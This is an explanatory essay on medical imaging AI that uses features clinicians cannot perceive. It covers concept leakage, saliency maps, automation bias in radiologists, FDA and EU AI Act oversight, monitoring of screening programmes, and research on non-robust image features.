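If a model reports "bone spur: 0.62", a doctor will take it to mean a spur is fairly likely. But the next part of the model receives the exact number, which can also vary with other things in the image, an effect researchers call leakage.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used handwritten digits to show that a network's concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. The researchers removed every four and five from the images, then trained one network to estimate whether each digit was a four and whether it was a five. The correct answer to both questions was therefore always no. A second network used only those two scores to tell odd digits from even ones. Anyone who knew only the true answers would have to guess and would be right half the time, but the network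 was right 69% of the time.

It could do this because the scores were not all exactly zero. A nine may look slightly more like a four than a nought does, so it may get a slightly higher "four" score. Two such scores together give some indication of which digit is in the image. The researchers had trained the concept network before introducing the odd-or-even task, so its training had not rewarded it for passing on that information.

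Leakage can be much greater when developers train both parts together. In another of Mahinpei's experiments, the correct answer depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts, but the researchers named only two of them in training. Predictions from the true values of those two can reach an AUC of at most 0.875. Predictions from the model's scores for them reached 0.999, so the scores must have carried information about the third.

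In a medical model, a score labelled "narrowed joint space" could also carry information about the hospital or the patient's race. A doctor would find the score reasonable and have no reason to correct it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) treats this leakage as a form of shortcut learning and notes that people can no longer read such a score as the probability that the finding is present.

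### Remedies for leakage

Rounding every score to yes or no before passing it on removes the fine differences, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a surprising amount about an image. Giving the model spare, unnamed concepts to hold the missing information did not keep unrelated information out of the named ones either. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses information theory to try to produce scores that contain all the information about their concept and nothing else.

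These remedies can greatly reduce accuracy if the named concepts leave out something important. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two bird classifiers that had only 22 named concepts. The strict model, which used nothing else, identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. The other model, which also used 500 unnamed values, identified 73.3% and estimated the named concepts almost as well.

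Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues that some leakage is necessary, and that developers should make it harmless. His method adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model for predicting well when given the true value of every named concept. Corrections then improved the leaky model's predictions, and it gave most weight to nearly the same named concepts as the strict model. He says such a model can still partly explain its predictions. However, features that humans cannot perceive could still enter through the 500 unnamed values.

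A doctor is also unlikely to correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested the effect of correcting 50 bird concepts one at a time. They trained models with Espinosa Zarlenga's method and tried 512 random orders of correction. Correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders, the model did worse at some point than it had with no corrections.

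A true correction can make a prediction worse if two errors had been cancelling out. Suppose a model overestimates bone spurs, and one of its unnamed values compensates by lowering the predicted grade. If a doctor corrects only the spurs, that value still lowers the grade, which becomes too low. Verghese and colleagues added a training penalty for any correction that makes the prediction worse. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst harm by 93%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. A doctor still cannot assume that every true correction will help.

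Developers can also measure leakage, but a low score may be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that one design scored almost zero because it predicts the label from the image, bypassing its concepts. A better check is to change the concepts and see whether the prediction changes as it should.

### Explanations added afterwards

Most medical networks have no such intermediate findings, so developers often add an explanation after training, which for images is usually a saliency map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed testing these maps by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers and making the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot show what the network learned. For example, if a model computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the simplest map consists of the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, so new weights must produce a new map.

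Two methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed the test. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes them as essentially edge detectors, meaning they mostly trace outlines in the image. Their maps can look convincing on an X-ray because the outlines of the heart and ribs are real.

Whether a saliency method passes the test can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. A developer would therefore have to repeat the test on images like those the model will receive.

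Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a study of seven saliency methods, which produce these maps, and ten conditions commonly diagnosed on chest X-rays. According to Harvard Catalyst, the maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the disease. The Decoder reports that the researchers suspect low resolution is the cause. The methods produce a grid of 14 × 14 squares and stretch it over an image of about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, so each square covers an area roughly 140 pixels wide.

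A saliency map can also miss the disease because the model based its prediction on something else. If a network relied on a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, an accurate map would highlight the token. The comparison with radiologists cannot show whether the map or the model is at fault, but either fault would be a reason not to use the map to confirm a diagnosis. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's leaders, said that saliency maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

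In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue more broadly that current explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors justified trust in a prediction about one patient, because the explanations can fail in individual cases. Ghassemi does see a use for them in auditing, where developers look for flaws and biases across many cases. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations may even make it harder for people to recognise a wrong prediction.

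Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this objection applies mainly to images. A highlighted area in an image does not show what the model recognised there, as Lang and colleagues also point out. In a health record, each input has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether a high blood sugar reading is a sensible reason for a prediction. Cinà and colleagues also think that explanations can help developers reject an implausible model before an expensive trial. They would train doctors who misinterpret explanations rather than abandon explanations, just as scientists' frequent misuse of p-values is no reason to abandon statistical tests.

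This is a reasonable defence of explanations in general, but even if it is right, the objection holds for images, where most known imperceptible features are found. It also does not show that training would help, since no training would let a doctor check a feature she cannot see.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejects such explanations for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that if an explanation always matched the original model, the model would be unnecessary. If the explanation sometimes differs, it is wrong for some patients, and a doctor may not know which ones. Rudin would rather developers build models that people can follow from the start, and she argues that these often predict just as well, particularly when the inputs are meaningful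 measurements. Cinà and colleagues agree that a simple, transparent model is preferable where possible. They cite a stroke model by Letham that was as accurate as the best algorithms and as easy to interpret as the scores doctors already use.

### What the restriction costs

The cases covered so far give a rough idea of when Rudin is right that restriction costs little.

| Prediction | From findings people can name | From an unrestricted network |
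|---|---|---|
| Referral from an OCT scan | 5.5% errors | 5.5% errors |
| Arthritis grade | Typical error 0.418 | Typical error 0.441 |
| Sex from the retina | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.97 |
| Knee pain | 10% of the variation | 16% of the variation |
| Breast cancer after a clear mammogram | AUC 0.61 | AUC 0.72 |
| Pancreatic cancer in scans read as normal | 39% of cancers flagged | About 45% to 53%, at the same false-alarm rate |

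The comparisons are uneven. The comparisons for sex use different groups of people, the one for breast cancer uses density as its only named finding, and the one for knee pain uses the radiologist's overall grade. The 39% figure for pancreatic cancer comes from two radiologists who could use anything they saw. A restricted model built for the purpose might do better in each case.

Restricting a model to findings a doctor can check did not measurably reduce performance when doctors already define the answer by what they see, as with an arthritis grade and most of the eye diseases in the Moorfields test. It reduced performance more when the label was an outcome or a fact about the patient, which can leave traces that nobody has described. A restricted knee model would lose the information about pain that radiologists' measures do not capture, and with it much of the explanation for Black patients'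 greater pain. The main purpose of REDMOD is to flag pancreas scans with no visible finding, which a restricted model could not do. Unless the information leaked back in, restriction would also make it much harder to predict race or insurance type from a chest X-ray, which few people would regret.

Researchers can add findings to the list, as they did with the clumps of tumour cells next to fat in bowel cancer, and so reduce the accuracy lost to the restriction. Developers could also run a restricted and an unrestricted network side by side, as De Fauw's team did in its test, and tell the doctor when the two disagree. She would then know which predictions might depend on something she cannot check.

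Research on retinal images has since moved towards less restricted models. IDx-DR remains on sale as LumineticsCore, but *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also describes DeepDR Plus, which predicts from a single photograph how diabetic eye disease will progress over five years. No lesion in the photograph can confirm or rule out that future outcome. General-purpose models such as RETFound are even less restricted, since their training starts before anyone specifies a disease or a finding.

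Developers could still train such a model to report named findings and base its predictions on those alone. Extracting the findings from a network that has already been trained is less promising. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the ten knee findings from the internal state of a standard network, the typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for models trained to report them. Newer and larger models may contain more of this information, but that would not show that their predictions depend on it.

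## Doctors and regulators judging predictions they cannot check

A model restricted to findings that doctors can check cannot use signals that nobody can name. A hospital that wants those signals needs another safeguard, usually a doctor who accepts or rejects each prediction. Suppose radiologists have read 10,000 mammograms as clear, and software flags 200 of them because of features people cannot see. Twenty of the 200 women have cancer, but a radiologist who looks at the flagged mammograms again sees nothing suspicious in any of them.

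| What she does | Women recalled | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrules every flag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts every flag | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Accepts half, chosen blindly | 100 | about 10 | about 90 |

A doctor who cannot check the software's flags makes no use of her judgement if she accepts or overrules all of them. Accepting half does not help, because one in ten of the women recalled has cancer whether she accepts all the flags or half. A hospital that wanted fewer recalls would do better to raise the software's cut-off, so that it still recalls the women with the highest scores.

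Her review is useful only if she is better than chance at telling correct flags from false ones. She probably would be if 15 of the 100 women she recalled had cancer, rather than the 10 expected by chance. To find out, the hospital would also have to test some of the women whose flags she overruled, because it cannot otherwise know how many cancers she missed.

### Flags that only the software raised

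In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, software and two radiologists each read the mammograms of about 55,000 women. Radiologists then discussed every mammogram that any of the three had flagged and decided whom to recall. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* (2025) reports that they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the software, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. But 22% of the recalled women in the software's group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the radiologist's group. Recalls therefore found about ten cancers per 1,000 women flagged only by the software, and about five per 1,000 flagged only by one radiologist.

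The researchers suggest that radiologists trust a colleague more than software, but acknowledge that the software may have flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. The figures fit both explanations. They do not prove that the radiologists were wrong to dismiss the other 95% of the software's flags, because the cancer rate among recalled women would also be high if the radiologists were good at picking out the few mammograms with a visible tumour. The researchers planned to count the cancers that later surfaced among the women not recalled.

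*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed about 260,000 women in Germany whose radiologists used AI software. If a radiologist read a mammogram as clear but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. If the 1,156 rejected alerts had been equally reliable, they would have pointed to another 219 cancers. The true number is probably much lower, because radiologists could look at the marked area and often judge for themselves.

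Radiologists also overrode the software on 8,032 mammograms it had labelled normal, sending them for further discussion. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with fewer than three when they accepted the software's alerts.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) reports that when the first opinion on a mammogram was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from software rather than a person. The readers also dismissed a few cancers that the software had correctly flagged.

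### How radiologists weigh a prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how doctors combine a software prediction with their own judgement. In the experiment, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various findings on chest X-rays from 324 patients. They saw the X-ray alone, or with the software's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. In part of the experiment, the same radiologist read the same patient's X-ray with and without the software's probabilities, so the researchers could measure how much the prediction changed the radiologist's estimate.

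The software's AUC was 0.85, better than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates reached 0.88. But when the radiologists saw the predictions, they moved their estimates towards them and were no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the software was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it was unsure.

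To explain this, the researchers fitted the equation

*log(final odds) = b × log(software's evidence) + d × log(own odds)*,

where the software's evidence is the number by which its prediction should multiply the odds. If that evidence is entirely new to her, a radiologist who weighs everything correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the software much too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being present, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the software's evidence should multiply those odds by 10. The new odds should be 10 to 4, or 71%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would arrive at only 35%.

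The radiologists also mistakenly acted as if everything in the software's prediction were new information. The software and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so part of the prediction repeats what she already knows, and she should count only the rest. When the software gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, although a correct calculation would on average have lowered them.

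This second mistake should matter less for an imperceptible feature, because a prediction based on something the doctor cannot see repeats little of what she already knows. According to the researchers' theory, a doctor whose only mistake is to give such a prediction too little weight still does better with it than without it. The experiment could not test this, because it used the average opinion of five specialist radiologists as the correct answer. If the software had detected a real sign that no radiologist can see, the researchers would have counted that detection as an error.

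Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should decide each case if radiologists continue to use predictions in this way. The best arrangement gave most cases either to the software alone or to a radiologist who did not see the prediction, and few to a radiologist who did. The Karolinska MRI trial was similar in that nobody had to recheck the mammogram to approve the software's score.

### Following wrong advice

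Doctors who give predictions too little weight on average can still follow a wrong one. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a category suggested by what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

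| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) cautions against applying these figures directly to clinics, because the researchers simulated the AI system. A clinic would also be unlikely to keep software that was wrong three times in ten. The experiment is still strong evidence that experience does not fully protect a doctor, even when she has learned to see the sign of disease.

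Newer experiments have used real software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes one in which ten British readers interpreted 60 mammograms without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues. On the 14 cancers the software missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed they also looked at these images slightly less intently, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

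The same readers wrongly recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the software had flagged, with specificity on those mammograms rising from 21% to 39%. Some of the fall in sensitivity may therefore have occurred because the readers were generally less willing to recall women in the second round. But if the effect is real, software that uses imperceptible features could make doctors worse at using the features they can see, because a doctor who is reassured by the absence of a flag may miss a tumour she would otherwise have seen.

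Experience seems to protect readers from software errors best when they can see the errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on scans of the brain's blood vessels, some of which the software had wrongly marked as showing a bulge. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the software, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times, presumably because they recognised the harmless anatomy that had triggered the false marks. They would not have this advantage with a feature they could not perceive. When Delavari's team asked people to tell men's retinas from women's, ophthalmologists did no better than people who had never studied a retinal photograph.

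Showing radiologists where the software found something may help, but again mainly with visible signs. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the software's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the recommendation before forming an opinion, they followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases, and in 17.8% when they also had a saliency map marking the areas behind the recommendation. They always used the maps in the last of three rounds, so practice may account for part of the improvement. If a radiologist checks a marked spot and sees nothing, that is evidence against a visible tumour, but not against a feature she could not have seen.

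Predictions can still help doctors. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports that readers of X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after correct feedback from software and 4.8 points less accurate after incorrect feedback. At those rates, feedback helps on balance if it is right more than about 26% of the time. The threshold is about 42% for students, who lost 9.6 points when the feedback was wrong. Useful software should easily exceed both thresholds, but it would still harm some patients while helping others.

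### The case for accepting unexplained predictions

In his 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London made an influential argument for relying on such predictions. He starts from the premise that doctors already use treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism is uncertain. If not knowing the mechanism were enough reason to reject a tool, doctors would have had to withhold both drugs.

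London also argues that an explanation is a poor guarantee that a treatment works, because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these can precede sudden death. The explanation was plausible, but in a randomised trial, patients who took either of two such drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took a placebo.

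The next premise is that careful testing can show that something works even if nobody knows why. A trial compares what happens to patients, so its result does not depend on any theory of the mechanism. London adds that when the explainable model is less accurate, insisting on an explanation means some patients will receive a worse diagnosis. He concludes that doctors should demand evidence that a model is accurate for a specific task and use it only for that task, but should not require an explanation as a general rule.

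Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a similar view in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that a person can be justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, even if she cannot follow the process. Most people trust a thermometer on this basis. For an algorithm, Durán and Jongsma look for evidence of reliability in formal testing, the stability of its results under varying conditions, its record of successes and failures, and the expert knowledge used to build it. They also doubt that transparency would settle whether to trust an algorithm, because someone would also have to vouch for any explanation produced by another algorithm.

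The cases in medical imaging differ a great deal by these standards. The software in the Karolinska trial is supported by a randomised trial but has not been shown to work with another manufacturer's machines. No trial of REDMOD's use in patients has been completed, and its sensitivity has not been tested at other hospitals. Durán and Jongsma also think a doctor should not act automatically on a prediction, even a reliable one. However reliable the software is, whether a woman with a high score should have another scan depends partly on how she weighs the chance of finding a tumour against the chance of needless tests.

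### Changed settings and missing reasons

The weakest part of the comparison with drugs is the assumption that a successful test will remain valid. An aspirin tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, but the brightness and texture of the pictures an imaging model receives depend on the machine, the staff and the patients, and any of these can change after the test.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports such a change in Britain. The researchers first tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 archived mammograms, where it had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because they count cancers that surfaced up to 39 months later. The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites in London without letting it affect any woman's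 care. They had set the cut-off using mammograms from 2016. On mammograms from 2023, the software flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the cut-off, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

When the researchers counted only cancers found at screening, the AUC was 0.98 in both periods, so the software was still ranking women well and only the cut-off had become unsuitable. Nobody needed an explanation of the software's predictions to notice or correct this, which is a fair point in favor of London's argument. But the problem was easy to notice because the share of women flagged was above the team's target. If the software had flagged the same number of women but picked the wrong ones, the team would have needed far longer to find out. An explanation can sometimes give earlier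 warning, as when De Fauw's tissue maps of the retina showed extra layers on scans from an unfamiliar machine.

Regulators also usually require trials in patients before they approve a new drug, whereas many imaging products reach the market based on accuracy tests. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), gives the example of computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of mammography software. American clinics adopted it widely and insurers paid for it, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the benefit its users had assumed. London's argument supports relying on tested predictions, so it does not support assuming that a product will benefit patients when its makers have tested only its accuracy.

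In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch raise a different objection, which would apply even to a model that never failed. They argue that patients can take part in decisions about their care only if doctors can give them reasons, which a doctor who relies on an opaque model cannot do. British screening already has a practical version of this problem. Kelly and colleagues found that the national screening software required staff to enter a reason for recalling a woman, but the AI does not provide one.

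A doctor can still tell a woman flagged by the Karolinska software that MRI found cancer in about one in 15 women with scores like hers. That is a good reason to accept a scan, and many patients would want to know little more. But it does not explain why her score is high, so she has no way to spot a mistake. If she were told that the software had reacted to a patch in her left breast, she could mention any past surgery there. An explanation matters more when the proposed treatment is harder to reverse. This is an argument for using unexplained flags to order tests but not to justify surgery.

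### What the FDA requires

In the United States, software that analyses a medical image to support a diagnosis is a medical device, and its manufacturer must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration. Most manufacturers do this by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For software that helps radiologists detect or diagnose disease, the agency's rules call for a test of the software alone and a study of whether it improves radiologists' readings. The manufacturer must describe the algorithm but does not have to show which features of the image it uses, so software that relies on features humans cannot perceive can still be authorised. The bigger weakness is limited testing, since Gichoya found that only about a third of the products cleared by 2021 had been validated at more than one institution.

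In American law, whether a doctor can check software's recommendations helps determine whether the software is regulated as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from this regulation. To qualify, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. It must also not analyse medical images, which rules out imaging models however well their developers explain them. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the condition about images is in the statute, so new guidance could not remove it.

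The independent-review test matters for software that works from other information, such as laboratory results. If a doctor can follow the software's reasoning, she acts as the check and the product may be exempt from regulation; otherwise, the FDA examines the evidence. This division of work is sensible if the evidence is good, because the agency can compare thousands of predictions with outcomes, while a doctor sees only her own patients.

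In 2025, Clairity Breast became the first product the FDA authorised to estimate a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from an ordinary screening mammogram. Although radiologists can look for a tumour on a mammogram, they cannot confirm a 3% risk by eye. That estimate is accurate if about three in every 100 women who receive it develop cancer within five years, which only a study of many women can establish. At a radiology conference in November 2025, researchers reported that 5.9% of women in the model's high-risk group had developed cancer within five years, compared with 1.3% in its average-risk group.

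By those figures, about 94% of the high-risk women did not develop cancer in that time. Authorisation allows the company to sell the score as an estimate of risk, but it does not show whether women benefit when doctors act on it. The Karolinska team needed a randomised trial to answer that kind of question.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

European law puts more emphasis on the person using the software. The EU's AI Act treats most AI in medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. The oversight measures can vary with the risk and the setting.

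The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 August 2028. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to that delay. Neither date has arrived, so no maker of imaging software has yet had to show that a product meets Article 14. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would remove medical devices from the direct scope of the high-risk rules and regulate their AI under medical device law instead.

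An overseer can perform several of these duties without being able to perceive the features the model uses. She can learn how often its flags are right, which patients and scanners its developers have tested it on, and how to read its score as a probability. She can also reject a prediction for reasons unrelated to the hidden feature, such as a scan that belongs to another patient, comes from an unsupported scanner, or shows an implant that the developers excluded from their tests.

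The duty to override is harder to fulfil because, for a technically sound scan of a suitable patient, the doctor has no basis for deciding when to override the prediction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* says that effective intervention depends on both the power to act and the understanding to recognise when action is needed, and warns that giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. A model that relies on imperceptible features cannot comply with Article 14 if regulators read it as requiring a doctor to judge whether each prediction is right, but it can comply if they accept oversight of the conditions of use and of results across many patients. The wording allows the second reading, which is also more honest because the first would encourage hospitals to record meaningless approvals.

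The Act does little to help patients obtain reasons. Its right to an explanation of individual decisions applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and emergency triage but not medical devices in general.

### Monitoring groups of patients

*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people examine results over days or weeks and then retrain the software or change how staff use it. Systemic oversight does not require anyone to perceive the feature, but it depends on results, and some results take much longer to arrive than others.

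| What a screening programme counts | When it has an answer | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women flagged | Days or weeks | Flags that go to the wrong women in the same numbers |
| Share of flags that further tests confirm | Weeks or months | Cancers in women without a flag |
| Cancers in women without a flag | Up to the next screening, three years later in Britain | Any fault that began recently |

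Suppose a programme screens 2,000 women a month, 16 of whom have a detectable cancer. If the share flagged doubles from 5% to 10%, the count rises from about 100 to 200, which would almost never happen by chance. If the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 75%, it finds about 12 of the 16 cancers instead of 14 or 15. Unchanged software would do that badly about one month in 15. The programme would therefore need several months of results to be confident that something was wrong, and the software would be missing more cancers than before during that time. Kelly and colleagues had this difficulty in London, where screening found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in their study and the figures varied widely from week to week.

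Hospitals could shorten the delay by pooling their results, particularly with others that use the same software on the same type of machine. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for general-purpose text models. In its example, a hospital uses one model to write three kinds of summary, and each kind omits information too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern. When staff combine the reports, they find that the omissions occur when the input is too long. Kellogg and colleagues consider some decline inevitable in models trained for a single medical task, because patients and outcomes change. They therefore expect hospitals to monitor those models for as long as they use them.

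Pesapane recommends that radiologists note every case in which they overrule the software or its reading replaces theirs. He argues that after a year the notes will show where the product fails in their department. This works well for signs that a radiologist can see. When the software relies on features she cannot perceive, the notes show only that the two disagreed, so the hospital also has to find out which was right.

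That is difficult if doctors decide who receives further tests. When a radiologist overrules a flag, the woman usually has no scan, so a correct flag can look like a false alarm until the cancer causes symptoms. The hospital could avoid this by offering scans to a random sample of the women whose flags the radiologist would overrule. In the example of 200 flags, suppose the radiologist wants to overrule 100 and the hospital scans 50 of those women anyway. Finding five cancers would mean that the rejected flags were as good as the average flag, and that the radiologist's review was removing the same proportion of cancers as of false alarms. Finding none would be fairly good evidence that the radiologist can tell correct flags from false alarms.

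Someone also has to be able to act on the results. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a manufacturer's planned changes in advance, which could include a new cut-off for a new machine. A hospital can set its own rules before it starts using the software, such as suspending it if the share of women flagged doubles or if further tests confirm fewer than half the expected number of cancers. These rules protect later patients better than earlier ones, because the hospital detects a fault only after the software has made enough mistakes.

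## Training signals in images and text that inspection misses

Training data can contain signals that people cannot see, just as the scans that a medical model reads can. Signals in training data change the model itself, and the change may affect its answers to questions unrelated to that data. Experiments with photographs and text show that people who inspect training data can badly misjudge what a model will learn from it.

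### Photographs with labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues divide useful features into robust and non-robust ones. A robust feature still predicts the label after the most damaging small change to each picture. Suppose a feature's agreement with the label, the average of y · f(x), is 0.8. If the worst small change lowers it by 0.1, the feature is robust because its agreement is still 0.7. A feature that starts at 0.3 and loses 0.5 is useful but non-robust, because its agreement falls to −0.2 and it now points to the wrong label. A dog's ears are robust because removing them would visibly change the picture, whereas a faint pattern in the pixels is non-robust because a small change can easily reverse it.

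The researchers tested whether a network could learn to classify photographs from non-robust features alone. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then took each training photograph, such as one of a dog, chose a new class, such as "cat", and calculated a tiny change to the pixels that made the network classify the photograph as a cat. They labelled the altered photograph "cat". A person still sees a dog, so the label looks like a mistake.

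They trained a new network on the altered photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. In one version of the experiment they chose the new classes at random, and in another they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a cat.

| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a collection of larger photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
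| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels that follow a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule produced the lowest accuracy, 43.7%, but the strongest evidence, because every visible feature in its training images pointed to the wrong class. A network that relied on those features, for example by calling anything with a dog's ears a cat, would get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. To score 43.7%, the network must have learned to recognise cats from the faint pattern that the alteration added, and ordinary photographs of cats must contain that pattern too.

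Networks of five different designs also learned from the relabelled photographs. The designs that learned most were also fooled most often by pictures altered to fool the original network, which suggests that different networks pick up the same faint patterns. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues welcome Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer's related finding that networks can classify photographs from fine detail alone, much as Gichoya's networks predicted race from high-pass filtered X-rays.

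### Are the faint patterns real?

Some of the accuracy may have come from very weak traces of visible features. Altering a photo of a dog so that a network classifies it as a cat might make the ears slightly more catlike, by too little for anyone to notice. If the labels are random, that change is the only link between ears and labels, and a network could learn it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the fixed rule guards against this, because the altered ears still look far more like a dog's than a cat's, so a network relying on them would choose the wrong class.

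Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, altered photographs so that they fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These pictures fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for pictures altered in the standard way. When he relabelled them by a fixed rule and trained a network on them, it scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, far below chance, as expected if it had learned to match visible features to the wrong labels. Some alterations therefore exploit a quirk of a single network, while others exploit patterns that many networks use. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed that every alteration works through useful features. When Nakkiran repeated their experiment with standard alterations, his networks scored 23.7% and 33.2%, depending on how he limited the size of the change. Both are below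 the original 43.7% but well above chance.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later argued that these patterns, known as non-robust features, are shortcuts useful for only one kind of training. They built sets of pictures that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways. One used labels and three did not, including one in which the network learned to fill in missing parts of a picture. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal state and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of training achieved with ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

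Both sides could be right, because the patterns predict the labels of new photographs, which is all the original definition of a useful feature requires, but seem to help little in learning anything else about pictures. The test photographs in both studies came from the same collections as the training photographs, so some of the patterns could also be artefacts of how people assembled those collections, like the metal tokens on X-rays. More recently, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributed the networks' weakness to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has separate units for.

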